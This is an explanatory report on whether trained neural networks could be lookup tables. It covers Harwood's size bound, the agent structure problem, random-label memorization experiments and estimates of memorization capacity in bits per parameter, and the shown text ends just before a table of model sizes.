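# Memorization capacity, simplicity bias and the compactness of trained networks

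## What is a size argument, and what does it assume about a network?

A size argument infers how a system works inside from its length and its behaviour. It is usually used to rule out a lookup table, a program that stores a separate entry for each input it handles and returns the matching output. A table gets longer with every input it covers, whereas a rule that covers all of them keeps the same length. So a short program that answers correctly on enough inputs cannot be a table. The argument interests people who study artificial intelligence because the inner workings of neural networks, the programs behind most current AI systems, are not written by hand and are harder to observe than their behaviour. But the argument assumes that the program is short, and it is far from obvious that neural networks are.

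Suppose two sealed boxes each take in a whole number and print the next one, so 41 gives 42. One box contains the rule "add one". The other contains a long list of numbers, each paired with the next one, and a small routine that looks up the input. Someone who tests a thousand numbers gets the same answers from both boxes, as long as the list includes those numbers. Testing another thousand wouldn't show which box contains the rule, because whoever made the list could have included those too. For any finite set of tests, some list would pass them all. The boxes give different answers only for numbers missing from the list, and the tester doesn't know which numbers those are.

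If the tester knows the length of the program, enough correct answers can rule out the list. The text of "add one" is the same length whether the tester tries two-digit or million-digit numbers, although longer numbers may need more working memory, which is separate from program length. The list needs a new row for each new number. If the tester knows that the box holds at most ten thousand bits of program, then the box will eventually have given more correct answers than any list of that length could supply.

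People made size arguments long before anyone applied them to neural networks. In *Universal Planning*, Ginsberg (1989) argued against giving a robot a table that prescribes an action for every situation. A robot with n yes-or-no sensors can face $2^n$ situations, which is more than a billion for thirty sensors. Ginsberg also counted electronic circuits, and found that even a circuit with arbitrary wiring needs a number of gates that grows exponentially with n to reproduce a typical assignment of actions to situations. He noticed that the same count seems to rule out planning too, since a computer that plans is also a collection of gates. He answered that the environment behaves in predictable ways, so the plans worth having are not typical ones. This matters for the rest of the report because a system can be compact only where its behaviour has a pattern to exploit.

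Philosophers have used arguments about size in the debate over machine minds. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson imagines a table that lists every possible conversation of up to $10^{20}$ bits, each with the reply a person would give next. The table is finite, so in principle a computer could pass for human by reading from it, but it would not fit in the observable universe. Several earlier writers had used this point against John Searle, who argued that a program could pass such a test and understand nothing. They replied that Searle's readers picture something like the giant table, and that a compact, efficient program able to carry on the conversation would have to contain representations of concepts, capacities for reasoning and much else that people expect of a mind. Aaronson found the reply extremely interesting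 but declined to endorse it. Its conclusion is ambitious, since showing that a program is not a table falls far short of showing that it contains a mind.

### Harwood's bound

In *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, Harwood (2025) set out to prove only the modest part and to calculate how short a lookup table can be.

Suppose the tester has tried the "add one" box on a hundred numbers, each a billion bits long. A table that writes out every input and output in full needs 200 billion bits. The table could instead store a short codeword for each entry, plus a small program that translates between the codewords and the full entries. Harwood still counts this as a lookup table, because one can point to a row and say which input and output it stands for. The shortest possible table is then the one with the best choice of codewords.

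Let the table have m cells, half of them for inputs and half for outputs. Some cells may hold the same entry, so let entry i occur $n_i$ times, and give it a codeword of $l_i$ bits. The table occupies

$$L=\sum_i n_i\,l_i .$$

Not all the codewords can be short. If the program is to tell where one ends and the next begins without separators, their lengths must satisfy the Kraft–McMillan inequality, $\sum_i 2^{-l_i}\le 1$. This works like a budget. A one-bit codeword uses up half of it, a two-bit codeword a quarter, a ten-bit codeword about a thousandth. The shortest table spends the whole budget, so the inequality becomes an equation, and the task is to minimize L subject to it. The standard method (Lagrange multipliers) gives $n_i=\lambda\ln 2\cdot 2^{-l_i}$ for some constant λ. Adding this up over all entries gives $m=\lambda\ln 2$, and substituting back gives

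$$l_i=\log_2\frac{m}{n_i},\qquad L_{\min}=\sum_i n_i\log_2\frac{m}{n_i}.$$

A value that fills a quarter of the cells gets a two-bit code, and one that appears once in 1,024 cells gets a ten-bit code. The total number of bits equals m, the number of cells, times the Shannon entropy of the entries, which measures how evenly the cells are spread over different values.

Harwood's example is a function that takes a string and appends a thousand zeros. A box with a program of a million bits seems to compute it. The tester chooses inputs so that no string appears twice anywhere in the table, which makes every $n_i$ equal to 1 and reduces the bound to $m\log_2 m$. This reaches a million at m ≈ 63,000 cells, or about 31,500 inputs. After that many correct answers, the program is not a lookup table. (It need not be computing the intended function either, since a different function might agree with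 it on everything tested.)

The bound is valid but weak, because it covers only the cells and leaves out the program that translates and searches. How much this omits depends on the strings. For the hundred numbers of a billion bits each above, the table has 200 distinct cells, and $200\log_2 200$ is about 1,530 bits, down from 200 billion. Most of the description's length has moved into the translating program. If the hundred inputs have no pattern, that program has to contain them in some form, and the true table is far longer than the bound. Harwood points out that a lower estimate for the translating program would let the tester stop sooner.

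### Inputs that need no storing

A more serious problem, in the other direction, is that Harwood's table stores inputs as well as outputs, which is often unnecessary. If the inputs come in a known order, such as 1, 2, 3 and so on, the program can store only a list of outputs and look up the 41st when someone enters 41. With n inputs and k possible outputs, this list takes $n\log_2 k$ bits.

Most behaviours cannot be specified in fewer than $n\log_2 k$ bits. There are $k^n$ ways to assign one of k outputs to each of n inputs, but fewer than $k^n$ programs shorter than $n\log_2 k$ bits, so some assignments have no shorter program. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) applies the same count to policies, which are rules that pick an action in each state of an environment. With n states and m actions there are $m^n$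 policies, so it takes $n\log_2 m$ bits to specify which one an agent follows.

In the appended-zeros example, this doubles the number of tests, from about 31,500 to about 63,000, because half the cells disappear. The gap is much wider for a function with few outputs. For a function that answers yes or no equally often, Harwood's formula counts $\log_2 2n$ bits for each of the n inputs and two bits for each output, which adds up to a million bits at roughly 53,500 inputs. But a million bits can store a million such answers if they are read by position, so someone who relied on Harwood's formula would rule out a table with only about a nineteenth of the inputs needed. If 99 answers in a hundred are "no", a good code needs only about 0.08 bits per answer, and a million bits cover about twelve million inputs.

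None of this contradicts Harwood's proof, which concerns programs that store a representation of each input-output pair and search through them. A list read by position falls outside that definition, but it is still a table in the ordinary sense, so anyone who wants to exclude tables in general should use the count for outputs alone.

### Hybrids, hashes and decoders

One reader of Harwood's post objected that his definition draws an arbitrary line between computing and looking up, since programs fall on a spectrum. The reader's example was a program that reduces its input to x mod N (the remainder after division by N) and then looks up the answer in a table of N rows. Harwood replied that such hybrids exist but the distinction still holds. Many inputs share each row, so no part of the program belongs to one particular input. The whole program is therefore not a table, and it can be shorter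 than the bound. He thought this was the right verdict, because a program that squares the last digit of a number by taking x mod 10 and looking up one of ten squares has captured something real about the function.

The same reader proposed a program that can check an answer but has no method for finding one, so it tries every possible output until one passes. Harwood asked how it could check whether y = f(x) without having calculated f(x). The reader had the stronger argument, since people can test numbers in an equation they can't solve. But a program that checks answers by a rule isn't a table either, so the bound still holds.

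Another reader asked about inputs outside the range that the table covers. Harwood had tacitly assumed that a table returns an error there, or at least a wrong answer. But a program could use a hash function, a fixed recipe that scrambles any input into a row number, so every input leads to some row. If the recipe happens to send the tested inputs to suitable rows, the program doesn't need to store the inputs. The reader suggested that the number of *distinct outputs* gives a more robust lower limit on the size of a table, and Harwood agreed that anyone who wants to exclude a table at every point in the program can rely only on that number. For a function that answers yes or no, the number is two, so size gives almost no support to the strongest version of the claim, that there is no lookup anywhere in the program.

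Decoders raise the same difficulty in another form. If a table may come with a program that decompresses it, that program could be powerful enough to regenerate the whole table from one line. Harwood answered that his compression applies to the cells, each of which keeps its own codeword. This excludes the one-line table, but it also means that a program shorter than the limit does not store its answers one by one. It exploits some regularity that several of them share, but the bound does not identify that regularity or show how the program exploits it.

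A third reader doubted that the distinction between a table and an algorithm was worth knowing, since calculating a function is just a very good way of compressing its table. Harwood conceded the point for a table that covers every possible input, but he cared about cases without one. A person holds no record of every possible sensation, and a language model is smaller than the set of sentences one could type into it. In such cases a table must fail on some inputs, while a rule may still work, so the difference in structure predicts a difference in behaviour on inputs that nobody has tried. The reader finally held that "table or algorithm?" almost always matters less than "which algorithm?", and that nearly all real programs mix tables and algorithms. Harwood reasonably called this fair.

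### Who relies on compactness

Harwood wrote the post while working with Alex Altair on the agent structure problem. Their research group, Dovetail, describes the problem on its page *Agent structure problem* as a conjecture, not yet formalized, that a system which behaves like an agent probably has the structure of one. Altair's working hypothesis is that this structure consists of a model of the world, a module that plans, and a representation of what the agent values. Scott Garrabrant posed the question in 2019. In *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, John Wentworth (2022) offered to judge attempts at a proof but said he would give no credit for results about behaviour alone. *Behavior versus structure* gives the same reason as Harwood for insisting on structure, which is that agent-like structure generalizes, whereas agent-like behaviour on some inputs need not.

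Altair (2024), in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, imagines running every possible policy in every environment of some large class and discarding those that perform badly. The remaining policies include giant tables, because a table can copy any successful policy. These tables have no real structure, so good performance alone doesn't guarantee agent structure. Altair therefore proposes an upper limit on a policy's description length, the number of bits needed to specify it. A table needs a row for every sequence of observations, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with time. With only two possible observations per step, a hundred steps give about $10^{30}$ rows. Too low a limit would exclude every policy that performs well, so he keeps it no lower than the length of a policy that really is an agent. He hopes eventually for a formula that calculates the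 least amount of agent structure a machine learning model can have from its number of parameters, how long it ran and how well it did. Altair also mentions a way to filter out tables without limiting length, by enlarging the class of environments until any given table lacks the rows it needs.

Altair imposes his limit by hand, but according to a much-cited argument, training produces one by itself. Following that argument requires knowing what training is.

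A neural network is a long arithmetic formula. Its input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture. The network multiplies these by adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, adds up the products, and applies a simple operation to each sum, such as replacing negative values with zero. It repeats this through many layers to produce an output. Training sets the weights. The programmer supplies examples and a loss, which is a score of how wrong the outputs are. Gradient descent then repeatedly calculates which direction to change each weight to lower the loss, and moves all the weights a small step that way. The programmer never specifies whether the network should find a rule or store the examples.

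Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, asked when a trained network would itself search for good actions, which they call mesa-optimization. One of their reasons to expect it is compression. They argue that some tasks require a complicated policy and that training generally favours solutions of low complexity, so training will tend towards a compressed form of the policy. A search procedure is one such form, because it replaces a long list of actions with a short method for working them out. In their example, if a maze is long enough, a list of every turn takes more bits than a general method for finding a path through any maze. A training process that selects for short descriptions might then produce a solver for all mazes, even if the network was trained on only one.

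The argument depends mainly on its premise about simplicity, which Hubinger and colleagues support on several grounds. A model's size strictly limits the complexity of what it can represent. Programmers often add explicit penalties on complexity, and networks seem biased toward simple functions even without them. Wentworth (2022), in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, adds that when a policy needs few parameters, the rest are free to vary, so more settings of the weights implement it and training is more likely to find one. Hubinger and colleagues also acknowledge limits to the argument. A classifier trained on random noise has nothing to compress. A penalty on running time would discourage search, which is slow. And evolution had to encode the plan of a brain in a short genome, whereas gradient descent adjusts the weights directly and has no such bottleneck.

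Another family of theorems derives a world model from competence alone, without assuming anything about size. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that accepts goals of up to n steps and assume only that it succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. They have it choose between two incompatible goals, and its choice indicates which is more likely to succeed. From enough such choices they recover the probability P that a given action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most $\sqrt{2P(1-P)/((n-1)(1-\delta))}$. When P is 0.5, for example, they can recover it to within 0.1 from an agent that succeeds half as often as the best possible agent on goals of 101 steps. The proof applies to any architecture. Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with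 episodic resets*, extend it to agents that see only part of their surroundings, and Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, derives world models and memory from good average performance. But because these proofs assume nothing about size, they cannot rule out a lookup table, as a size argument is meant to. A giant table listing the right choice for every goal and history would meet the conditions of Richens and colleagues, who say they prove that a model is *encoded* in the policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. Harwood and colleagues likewise measure how much information an optimal policy contains about its environment, not what form that information takes.

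### Three meanings of "compact"

So we need the size argument to establish what a network's competence cannot. But people who call a network compact may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

People who call a trained network small may mean that its weights occupy few bits in memory. This is simple to calculate, since a million weights at 16 bits each occupy 16 million bits. They may mean that the network can be compressed into a shorter description from which a machine could rebuild it, or something that behaves almost identically. Or they may mean that a short program can compute the same function, whatever the network itself looks like.

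The standard measure of this last idea is Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it, and that of a function is the length of the shortest program that computes it. The first million digits of π have low complexity, since a few lines of code generate them. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. Fewer than one in five hundred strings of a given length has a program at least ten bits shorter than itself. No general method can calculate Kolmogorov complexity. Finding a program shows that the complexity is no higher than that program's length, but failing to find a shorter one doesn't show that none exists. The complexity also depends on the programming language. Switching languages changes it by at most a constant, which theorists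 usually ignore, though Carlsmith, in *Scheming AIs*, doubts that one can always ignore it when comparing particular networks.

The three senses are ordered. A network with a small stored size has a short description, namely its own weights. A network with a short description computes a function with a short program, because the description plus a fixed routine that rebuilds and runs the network is such a program. Neither implication holds in reverse. If the list in the box ran to a million rows, the outputs alone would take about twenty million bits. The box would still contain a list, even though that list can be compressed losslessly to the one-line instruction "print the numbers from 2 to 1,000,001" and the function it covers is very simple. The definitions don't settle whether simple functions nonetheless tend to come with orderly mechanisms in real networks.

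Harwood's bound and claims about what training favours use different senses of length. The bound concerns the length of the program actually in the box, which for a network is its stored size. The programmer fixes stored size before training starts, by choosing the number of weights and the bits per weight, and gradient descent changes only the weights' values. So when Hubinger and colleagues argue that training favours compressed policies, their claim can only concern the other two senses, apart from their remark about the hard limit that model size imposes. Carlsmith, who finds talk of simplicity in this area "often problematically vague", distinguishes the length of a network's algorithm rewritten in a language such as Python from the number of the network's parameters that the algorithm takes up. Wentworth's point about free parameters concerns the latter. In a comment on Wentworth's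 post, Ivan Vendrov objected that training finds weights of small magnitude, which is different from finding a short description in any of these senses.

So even if training strongly favours simplicity, a network large enough to hold a lookup table could still contain one. Ruling out the table directly requires comparing the network's stored size with the number of bits needed to write out its behaviour. Stored size is a generous measure of capacity, because training may be unable to use every bit. Researchers estimate the usable part by training networks on random labels, which are answers assigned by chance that a network can only memorize.

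## How much can a network memorize?

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) ran the best-known experiment of this kind in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They took CIFAR10, a standard collection of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, and replaced every label with a random class. They then trained several ordinary image classifiers on the relabeled photographs, with the same settings as for the true labels.

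The figures below come from runs without regularization, meaning measures that discourage a network from merely fitting its training data. Inception and AlexNet are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. The perceptrons are simpler networks with 512 units in each hidden layer.

| Network | Weights | Random labels fitted | Accuracy on unseen photographs after training on true labels |
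| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inception (small version) | 1,649,402 | 100% | 85.75% |
| AlexNet (small version) | 1,387,786 | 99.82% | 76.07% |
| Perceptron, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100% | 52.39% |
| Perceptron, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 99.34% | 50.51% |

After training on random labels, each of these networks classified about 10% of unseen photographs correctly, the same as guessing. A full-sized Inception network also fitted 95.20% of random labels on ImageNet, a much larger dataset with 1,281,167 training photographs in 1,000 classes. It again used settings chosen for the true labels.

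Zhang and colleagues report that training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer than training on true labels. The networks could even fit labels for images of random noise, and they started to converge sooner on those than on real photographs with random labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest that noise images lie further apart than photographs of the same kind of object, which makes it easier to give them arbitrary labels.

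Regularization did less to prevent memorization than its purpose would suggest. With weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step, Inception and the larger perceptron still fitted all the random CIFAR10 labels, and the smaller perceptron fitted 99.21%. Only AlexNet failed to converge. On ImageNet, weight decay lowered the share of random labels fitted from 95.20% to 87.81%. Networks trained on true labels also generalized without regularization. Without weight decay or random cropping, Inception's accuracy on unseen CIFAR10 photographs fell only from 89.05% to 85.75%. Its accuracy on ImageNet fell further, from 77.84% to 59.80%, but remained far above the 0.1% expected from guessing.

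### Room for any labels

Zhang and colleagues also proved that quite a small network has room for any labels at all. Take n different points, each a list of d numbers, and choose any target value for each. Some network with two layers and 2n + d weights outputs exactly those values. It has the form

$$c(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j\,\max(\langle a,x\rangle-b_j,\;0),$$

where ⟨a, x⟩ means multiplying each of the d numbers in x by the matching number in a and adding up the results. The weights are the d numbers in a, the n thresholds $b_j$ and the n output weights $w_j$.

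In the proof, the first layer reduces each point to a single number, ⟨a, x⟩, and almost any choice of a gives different points different numbers. These numbers order the points along a line. Unit j has its threshold just before the j-th point, so it outputs zero for every earlier point and a positive number for that point and every later one. The first point therefore activates only the first unit, the second activates the first two, and so on.

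We can now set the output weights one at a time. For example, let three points fall at 1, 2 and 3, with thresholds of 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 and targets of 1, 0 and 1. At the first point only the first unit is on, with an output of 0.5, so its weight must be 2. At the second point the first unit contributes 2 × 1.5 = 3. The second unit has an output of 0.5 there, so its weight must be −6 to cancel this. The same calculation gives a third weight of 10. Each new weight corrects the output at its own point and leaves the outputs at earlier points unchanged, because its unit is off at those points. This works for any targets and any number of points.

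The finished network is nearly a lookup table, with one unit for each stored point. It needs 102,352 weights for CIFAR10, where Zhang and colleagues cropped each photograph to 2,352 numbers. Their Inception network had sixteen times as many weights. The weights in the proof come from solving equations, so the proof doesn't show that gradient descent would find them, but the experiments show that gradient descent finds some solution.

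However, the theorem counts weights, each of which can have as many digits as it needs, while an argument about size has to count bits. For example, *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof by Kajitsuka and Sato that a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, can store N labels with only about $\sqrt N$ weights, ignoring logarithmic factors. A million random yes-or-no labels contain a million bits, so if a thousand weights store them, each weight must hold about a thousand bits. Real networks use 16 or 32 bits per weight.

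### Permitting a table and being one

The random-label experiments show that these architectures, trained by gradient descent, can memorize a list of training labels. The 50,000 random CIFAR10 labels contain about 166,000 bits, and Inception stored them all in 1.65 million weights. We therefore can't argue that such a classifier must have found a rule because it had no room for the list.

When trained on the true labels, the same Inception network classified about 86% of unseen photographs correctly, whereas a table of the training photographs would have no entry for any of them. But this accuracy doesn't prove that the network has stopped storing examples. A program that stores its examples one by one can also generalize well if it has a good measure of similarity. Zhang and colleagues tested a kernel method, which keeps every training image and classifies a new one by a weighted comparison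 with all of them. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, it fitted every training label exactly and got only 1.2% of unseen digits wrong.

A network can also learn a pattern and memorize the exceptions to it at the same time. When Zhang and colleagues randomized only some of the CIFAR10 labels, the networks still fitted every label, and their accuracy on unseen photographs fell steadily as the share of random labels grew.

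Even a network trained on purely random labels may not work like a table. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained twenty convolutional networks on the same random CIFAR10 labels, from different random starting weights. The networks ended up agreeing almost perfectly on the training photographs, but on unseen photographs they grew more confident and disagreed more with one another as training went on. Networks trained on true labels disagreed little on either set. If the memorizing networks had all given each unseen photograph the label of its nearest training example, by some shared measure of nearness, they would have agreed there too. They disagreed somewhat less than if their top labels had been independent, but this difference nearly vanished with random pixels in place of photographs. A memorizing network's output away from its training data therefore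 depends mostly on its starting weights. In this respect it behaves like the hash-based table that one of Harwood's readers described, where every input leads to some row, even if nobody intended it to.

Attri and Guth also varied the size of the dataset. They reasoned that if a network stored each label separately, the number of times it had to see an example before memorizing it shouldn't depend on how many unrelated examples there were. Instead, this number fell as the dataset grew. Fitting 95% of n random labels took roughly 34.7 + b/n passes through the data, with b around 75,000. That is about 59 passes for 3,125 photographs and 36 for all 50,000. They conclude that arbitrary associations are not stored wholly independently. But the decline may just reflect a fixed number of steps needed to get training started on any data. Multiplying the formula by n gives a total of 34.7n + b presentations,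 and b was nearly the same for true labels, random labels and random pixels. At 108 examples per training step, b comes to about 700 steps.

Their results on width are easier to interpret. The width a network needed to memorize random labels grew roughly as the 0.4th power of the number of labels, and as the 0.5th to 0.7th power when the pictures were random too. The number of weights in such a network grows roughly as the square of its width, so the number needed rose roughly in proportion to the amount of data. This is about what we would expect if each weight stored a fixed number of bits.

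In *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025) trained networks on partly or wholly shuffled labels, then tried to predict the true class of unseen pictures from the activity of single layers. With one exception, at least one layer gave much better predictions than the network's own output. So networks that memorize shuffled labels still contain the information needed to classify correctly. That information need not have come from training, because even untrained layers preserve a good deal about a picture.

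Anagnostidis, Bachmann and colleagues (2022), in *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization*, tested networks trained on random labels against an untrained one. They classified unseen CIFAR10 photographs by comparing their internal representations with those of correctly labelled ones. The untrained network's representations gave 40.6% accuracy, and training on random labels cut this to 12.4%. But when they also applied data augmentation, which crops, flips and recolours each photograph differently each time it appears, accuracy rose to 76.2%. The network still fitted the random labels perfectly, but it did so in its last layers, while the earlier ones learned useful features.

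Their explanation depends on the network's limited size. Augmentation produces far more distinct pictures than the network could store separately, so the network can fit the labels only by detecting what the versions of each photograph, which all share a label, have in common. Limited capacity apparently kept the network from simply storing a list of pictures and labels, even though the labels were arbitrary. Predicting when capacity will run short requires knowing how much a network can hold.

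### Counting the bits

The usual measure is memorization capacity, the largest number of bits of patternless data that one can train a network to store. The random-label experiments give only a weak lower limit on it. Inception stored 166,000 bits, or a tenth of a bit per weight, and nothing suggests that it had reached its capacity.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2026), in *How much can language models memorize?*, filled language models to capacity by training them on sequences of tokens picked uniformly at random. Tokens are words or pieces of words, and a language model reads a sequence of them and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Ordinary text is unsuitable for measuring storage because a model can predict a sentence well either by having stored it or by knowing English. Random sequences have no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only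 by storing them.

The number of bits in such data is known exactly. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) applied the same method to sequences of 64 tokens, each picked from 2,048 possibilities. One token takes $\log_2 2048 = 11$ bits to specify, so a sequence takes 704 bits.

After training, one measures how many bits it takes to specify a sequence with the model's help. A standard technique, arithmetic coding, turns any set of predictions into a compressed file. If the model assigns probability p(x) to a sequence x, the file takes about $-\log_2 p(x)$ bits, so good predictions give short files. The amount that the model has memorized about x is the saving,

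$$m(x)=\max\bigl(0,\;704+\log_2 p(x)\bigr).$$

For example, if the model gives every correct token a probability of one half, the file takes 64 bits and the model has memorized the other 640. The total amount memorized is the sum of these savings over the training set.

The last step is to repeat this with larger and larger training sets. The total first rises with the amount of data, because the model stores nearly everything, and then levels off at the model's capacity. In one of the runs by Tan and colleagues, a model with 197,000 trainable weights stored 620,000 bits when the data contained 1.4 million bits, the same when it contained 2.9 million, and 653,000 when it contained 5.8 million. They also scored random sequences the model had never seen and found savings of less than a quarter of a bit per sequence, so the savings on the training data were stored information.

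Morris and colleagues found that the plateau rises in proportion to the number of parameters, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. The figure was 3.51 for parameters kept in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format, and 3.83 in 32-bit format, so doubling the stored size of the network raised its capacity by only 9%. The two formats cover almost the same range of magnitudes, and the extra 16 bits all go into finer digits, which training evidently uses very little. The information memorized amounted to about 22% of the stored bits in the shorter format and 12% in the longer one, so stored size overstates what this training could memorize by a factor of four to nine.

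### Why the estimates differ

Other groups have arrived at figures between 0.8 and 4 bits per parameter, with different data and different training.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much factual information a language model stores. They invented up to twenty million people, gave each a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, and wrote these details up as short English biographies. Because they chose the values at random from lists of known length, they could calculate how many bits of information each contained. A birth date picked from 67,200 possibilities contains about 16 bits, an employer picked from 263 about 8, and the whole record about 47, not counting the name and pronoun. From how well a trained model predicted the details, they calculated the least number of bits it must have stored. This minimum was close to 2 bits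 per parameter across several architectures when each fact appeared a thousand times in training. With a hundred appearances, it was 1 bit per parameter. When seven eighths of the training text was useless, storage of facts seen a hundred times fell by a factor of twenty. Marking the useful text with a special token at the start reduced the loss to a factor of two.

Basareh and colleagues trained small transformers on random facts of the form "subject, relation, object" and looked for the narrowest network that could recall every one. They report that the number of facts a transformer can hold grows exponentially with its width, far faster than earlier studies had suggested. But this result leaves out the embedding table, which stores a list of numbers for every subject and object, so it grows as these are added. For their largest dataset of 49,920 facts, the rest of the network had 4,617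 weights. The facts contain about 700,000 bits, so those weights alone would have to store about 150 bits each, more than any number format they used allows. Most of the information must be in the embedding table, which made up 99% of the weights. Counting every weight, they found 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter for the larger datasets, with signs of levelling off.

The lowest estimate, 0.785 bits per parameter, comes from *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026). Song and Ye needed a capacity figure to predict when small networks generalize long after fitting their training data, so they trained transformers of roughly 5,500 to 21,000 weights to give random answers to random four-token inputs. Several features of their set-up probably lowered the estimate. They used strong weight decay and dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training, and both make exact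 storage harder. They also counted only the information in the answers, about 6.8 bits each, although the network had to tell the inputs apart too. They didn't vary these conditions separately when measuring capacity, so nobody knows how much each contributed.

Training length explains some of the differences, but not the gap between 2 and 3.6 bits per parameter. Basareh and colleagues showed their networks each fact up to 40,000 times, forty times as often as Allen-Zhu and Li, and still measured about 2. A likelier cause is that they required perfect recall, while the plateau method also counts partial knowledge of a dataset too large to store, which gives a higher total. In Tan and colleagues' data, one set of trainable weights stored 98% of the information in 800 random sequences (1.01 bits per parameter) but 54% of the information in 3,200 sequences (2.22 bits per parameter). Requiring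 near-perfect recall would have produced a much lower capacity estimate for the same weights.

Tan and colleagues measured the capacity of adapters, small sets of new weights that people train on top of a finished network whose own weights stay fixed. The common type, LoRA, adds the product of two thin matrices to each large weight matrix, and the width of the thin matrices is the adapter's rank. When every weight of a base model with 2.2 million weights was trained, the model stored 3.95 bits per parameter, close to the 3.83 that Morris and colleagues reported. Adapters stored between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per *trainable* parameter, and those with higher ranks stored more per parameter. Capacity also depended on where the adapter was placed. With about 37,000 trainable weights, an adapter stored 3.06 bits per parameter in the layers that process each token separately, and 2.03 in the attention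 layers, which move information between tokens.

The fixed part of the network can also make an adapter's capacity look smaller than it is. When Tan and colleagues attached an adapter to a base model with random weights, they measured only 0.71 bits per parameter. The random model's outputs were so small that it could never give any token a probability above about 2%, however much the adapter had stored. Adding one trainable number that multiplied all the outputs raised the measurement to 3.23 bits per parameter, so the lower figure does not show that an adapter needs a trained network underneath it.

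All of these figures are lower bounds, because each measures what one training procedure stored, and a better procedure might store more. Tan and colleagues found that their measurement for full training rose from 3.04 to 3.95 bits when they lengthened the run from 16,000 steps to 256,000, and it was still rising slowly at the end. Basareh and colleagues found that their networks looked far less efficient when they tuned only the learning rate and batch size, as earlier studies had done, than when they also tuned several other settings.

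A size argument needs an upper bound on what a network can store, and failing to train a table into a network is weaker evidence than a proof that the table would not fit. The only certain limit is the stored size of the weights, at 16 or 32 bits each. Rounding the weights after training can tighten this limit. Allen-Zhu and Li rounded theirs to 8 bits without losing any stored facts, so the rounded network cannot contain a table larger than 8 bits per weight. Rounding to 4 bits cut the stored knowledge to 0.7 bits per parameter. Measured capacity supports the more modest claim that ordinary training would be unlikely to produce a table much larger than about 4 bits per weight.

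A network can also store far less than its capacity when it can do the task without memorizing the data. Tan and colleagues trained an adapter with 2.2 million weights on 2,000 three-digit additions. At 2 bits per parameter, it could have held over four million bits. To estimate how much it had stored about those particular sums, they measured how much better it predicted their answers than the answers to sums it had not seen, then subtracted the same difference for adapters trained on other additions. The result was about 193 bits, or a tenth of a bit per sum. The base model could already do most of the additions, so there was little to store. But when they planted random two-digit codes in the training data for another task, the same kind of adapter stored 92% of the information in them.

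## Could a network store a table of everything it does?

The answer depends heavily on which inputs the table must cover. A table of the training examples can be tiny compared with a table of every input the network handles well.

### Image classifiers

The training labels of CIFAR10 take $50{,}000\times\log_2 10$ or about 166,000 bits, which fit easily in a small network. At 3.6 bits per weight, the small Inception network that Zhang and colleagues trained could hold 5.9 million bits, or 36 times as much. The figure of 3.6 comes from language models and may not carry over exactly to image classifiers, but even at 0.785 bits per weight, the lowest published estimate, the network could hold the labels nearly eight times over.

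ImageNet's 1,281,167 labels, with 1,000 classes, take about 12.8 million bits. The full-sized Inception network has roughly 24 million weights, which gives it a capacity of 86 million bits at 3.6 bits per weight and 19 million at 0.785. So this table fits too, and the random-label experiment nearly proves it, since the network fitted 95.20% of random ImageNet labels. To see how much it had stored, we need to know the size of a table that is allowed some mistakes. If n inputs have k equally common answers and the table may be wrong on a fraction D of them, the shortest table takes about

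$$n\bigl[\log_2 k-H(D)-D\log_2(k-1)\bigr],\qquad H(D)=-D\log_2 D-(1-D)\log_2(1-D)$$

bits. The two subtracted terms are what it would cost to correct the table afterwards: H(D) bits per input to mark which entries are wrong, and $\log_2(k-1)$ bits for the right answer to each of those. With D = 0.048 and k = 1,000, corrections cost 0.76 bits per photograph, down from 9.97 bits for the whole label. The network must therefore have stored about 11.8 million bits, or half a bit per weight.

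These counts don't include the photographs, because a hash-based table doesn't need to store its inputs. For any n chosen inputs, such a table can take up little more space than the answers alone.

So both networks are large enough to store a table of their training labels. The small Inception network is too small, however, to store a table of every photograph it might be shown. Without regularization, it classified about 86% of unseen photographs correctly, and a table with that accuracy needs 2.3 bits per photograph. The network's 5.9 million bits would cover 2.6 million photographs, and using all 32 bits of every weight would cover only 23 million. People have taken far more photographs than that of cats, ships and the other CIFAR10 classes. If the network is equally accurate on all of them, it can't have a separate entry for each one. This isn't a strong conclusion, though, because one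 entry might cover many similar photographs.

### Language models

Even the training set of a language model is too large for the model to store. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens of text. At 3.6 bits per weight, it can hold about 29 billion bits, or 0.002 bits per token. Its stored size, at 16 bits per weight, sets a firmer limit of less than 0.009 bits per token. As a rough guess, a token of ordinary text takes two bits to specify for someone who already knows the language well, though the argument doesn't need an exact figure. At 3.6 bits per weight, the model could then hold about one in a thousand of its training tokens.

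The ratio is less extreme for the largest recent models. *K2-Horizon* (2026) documents six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) give the sizes of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The last column below assumes 3.6 bits per weight.

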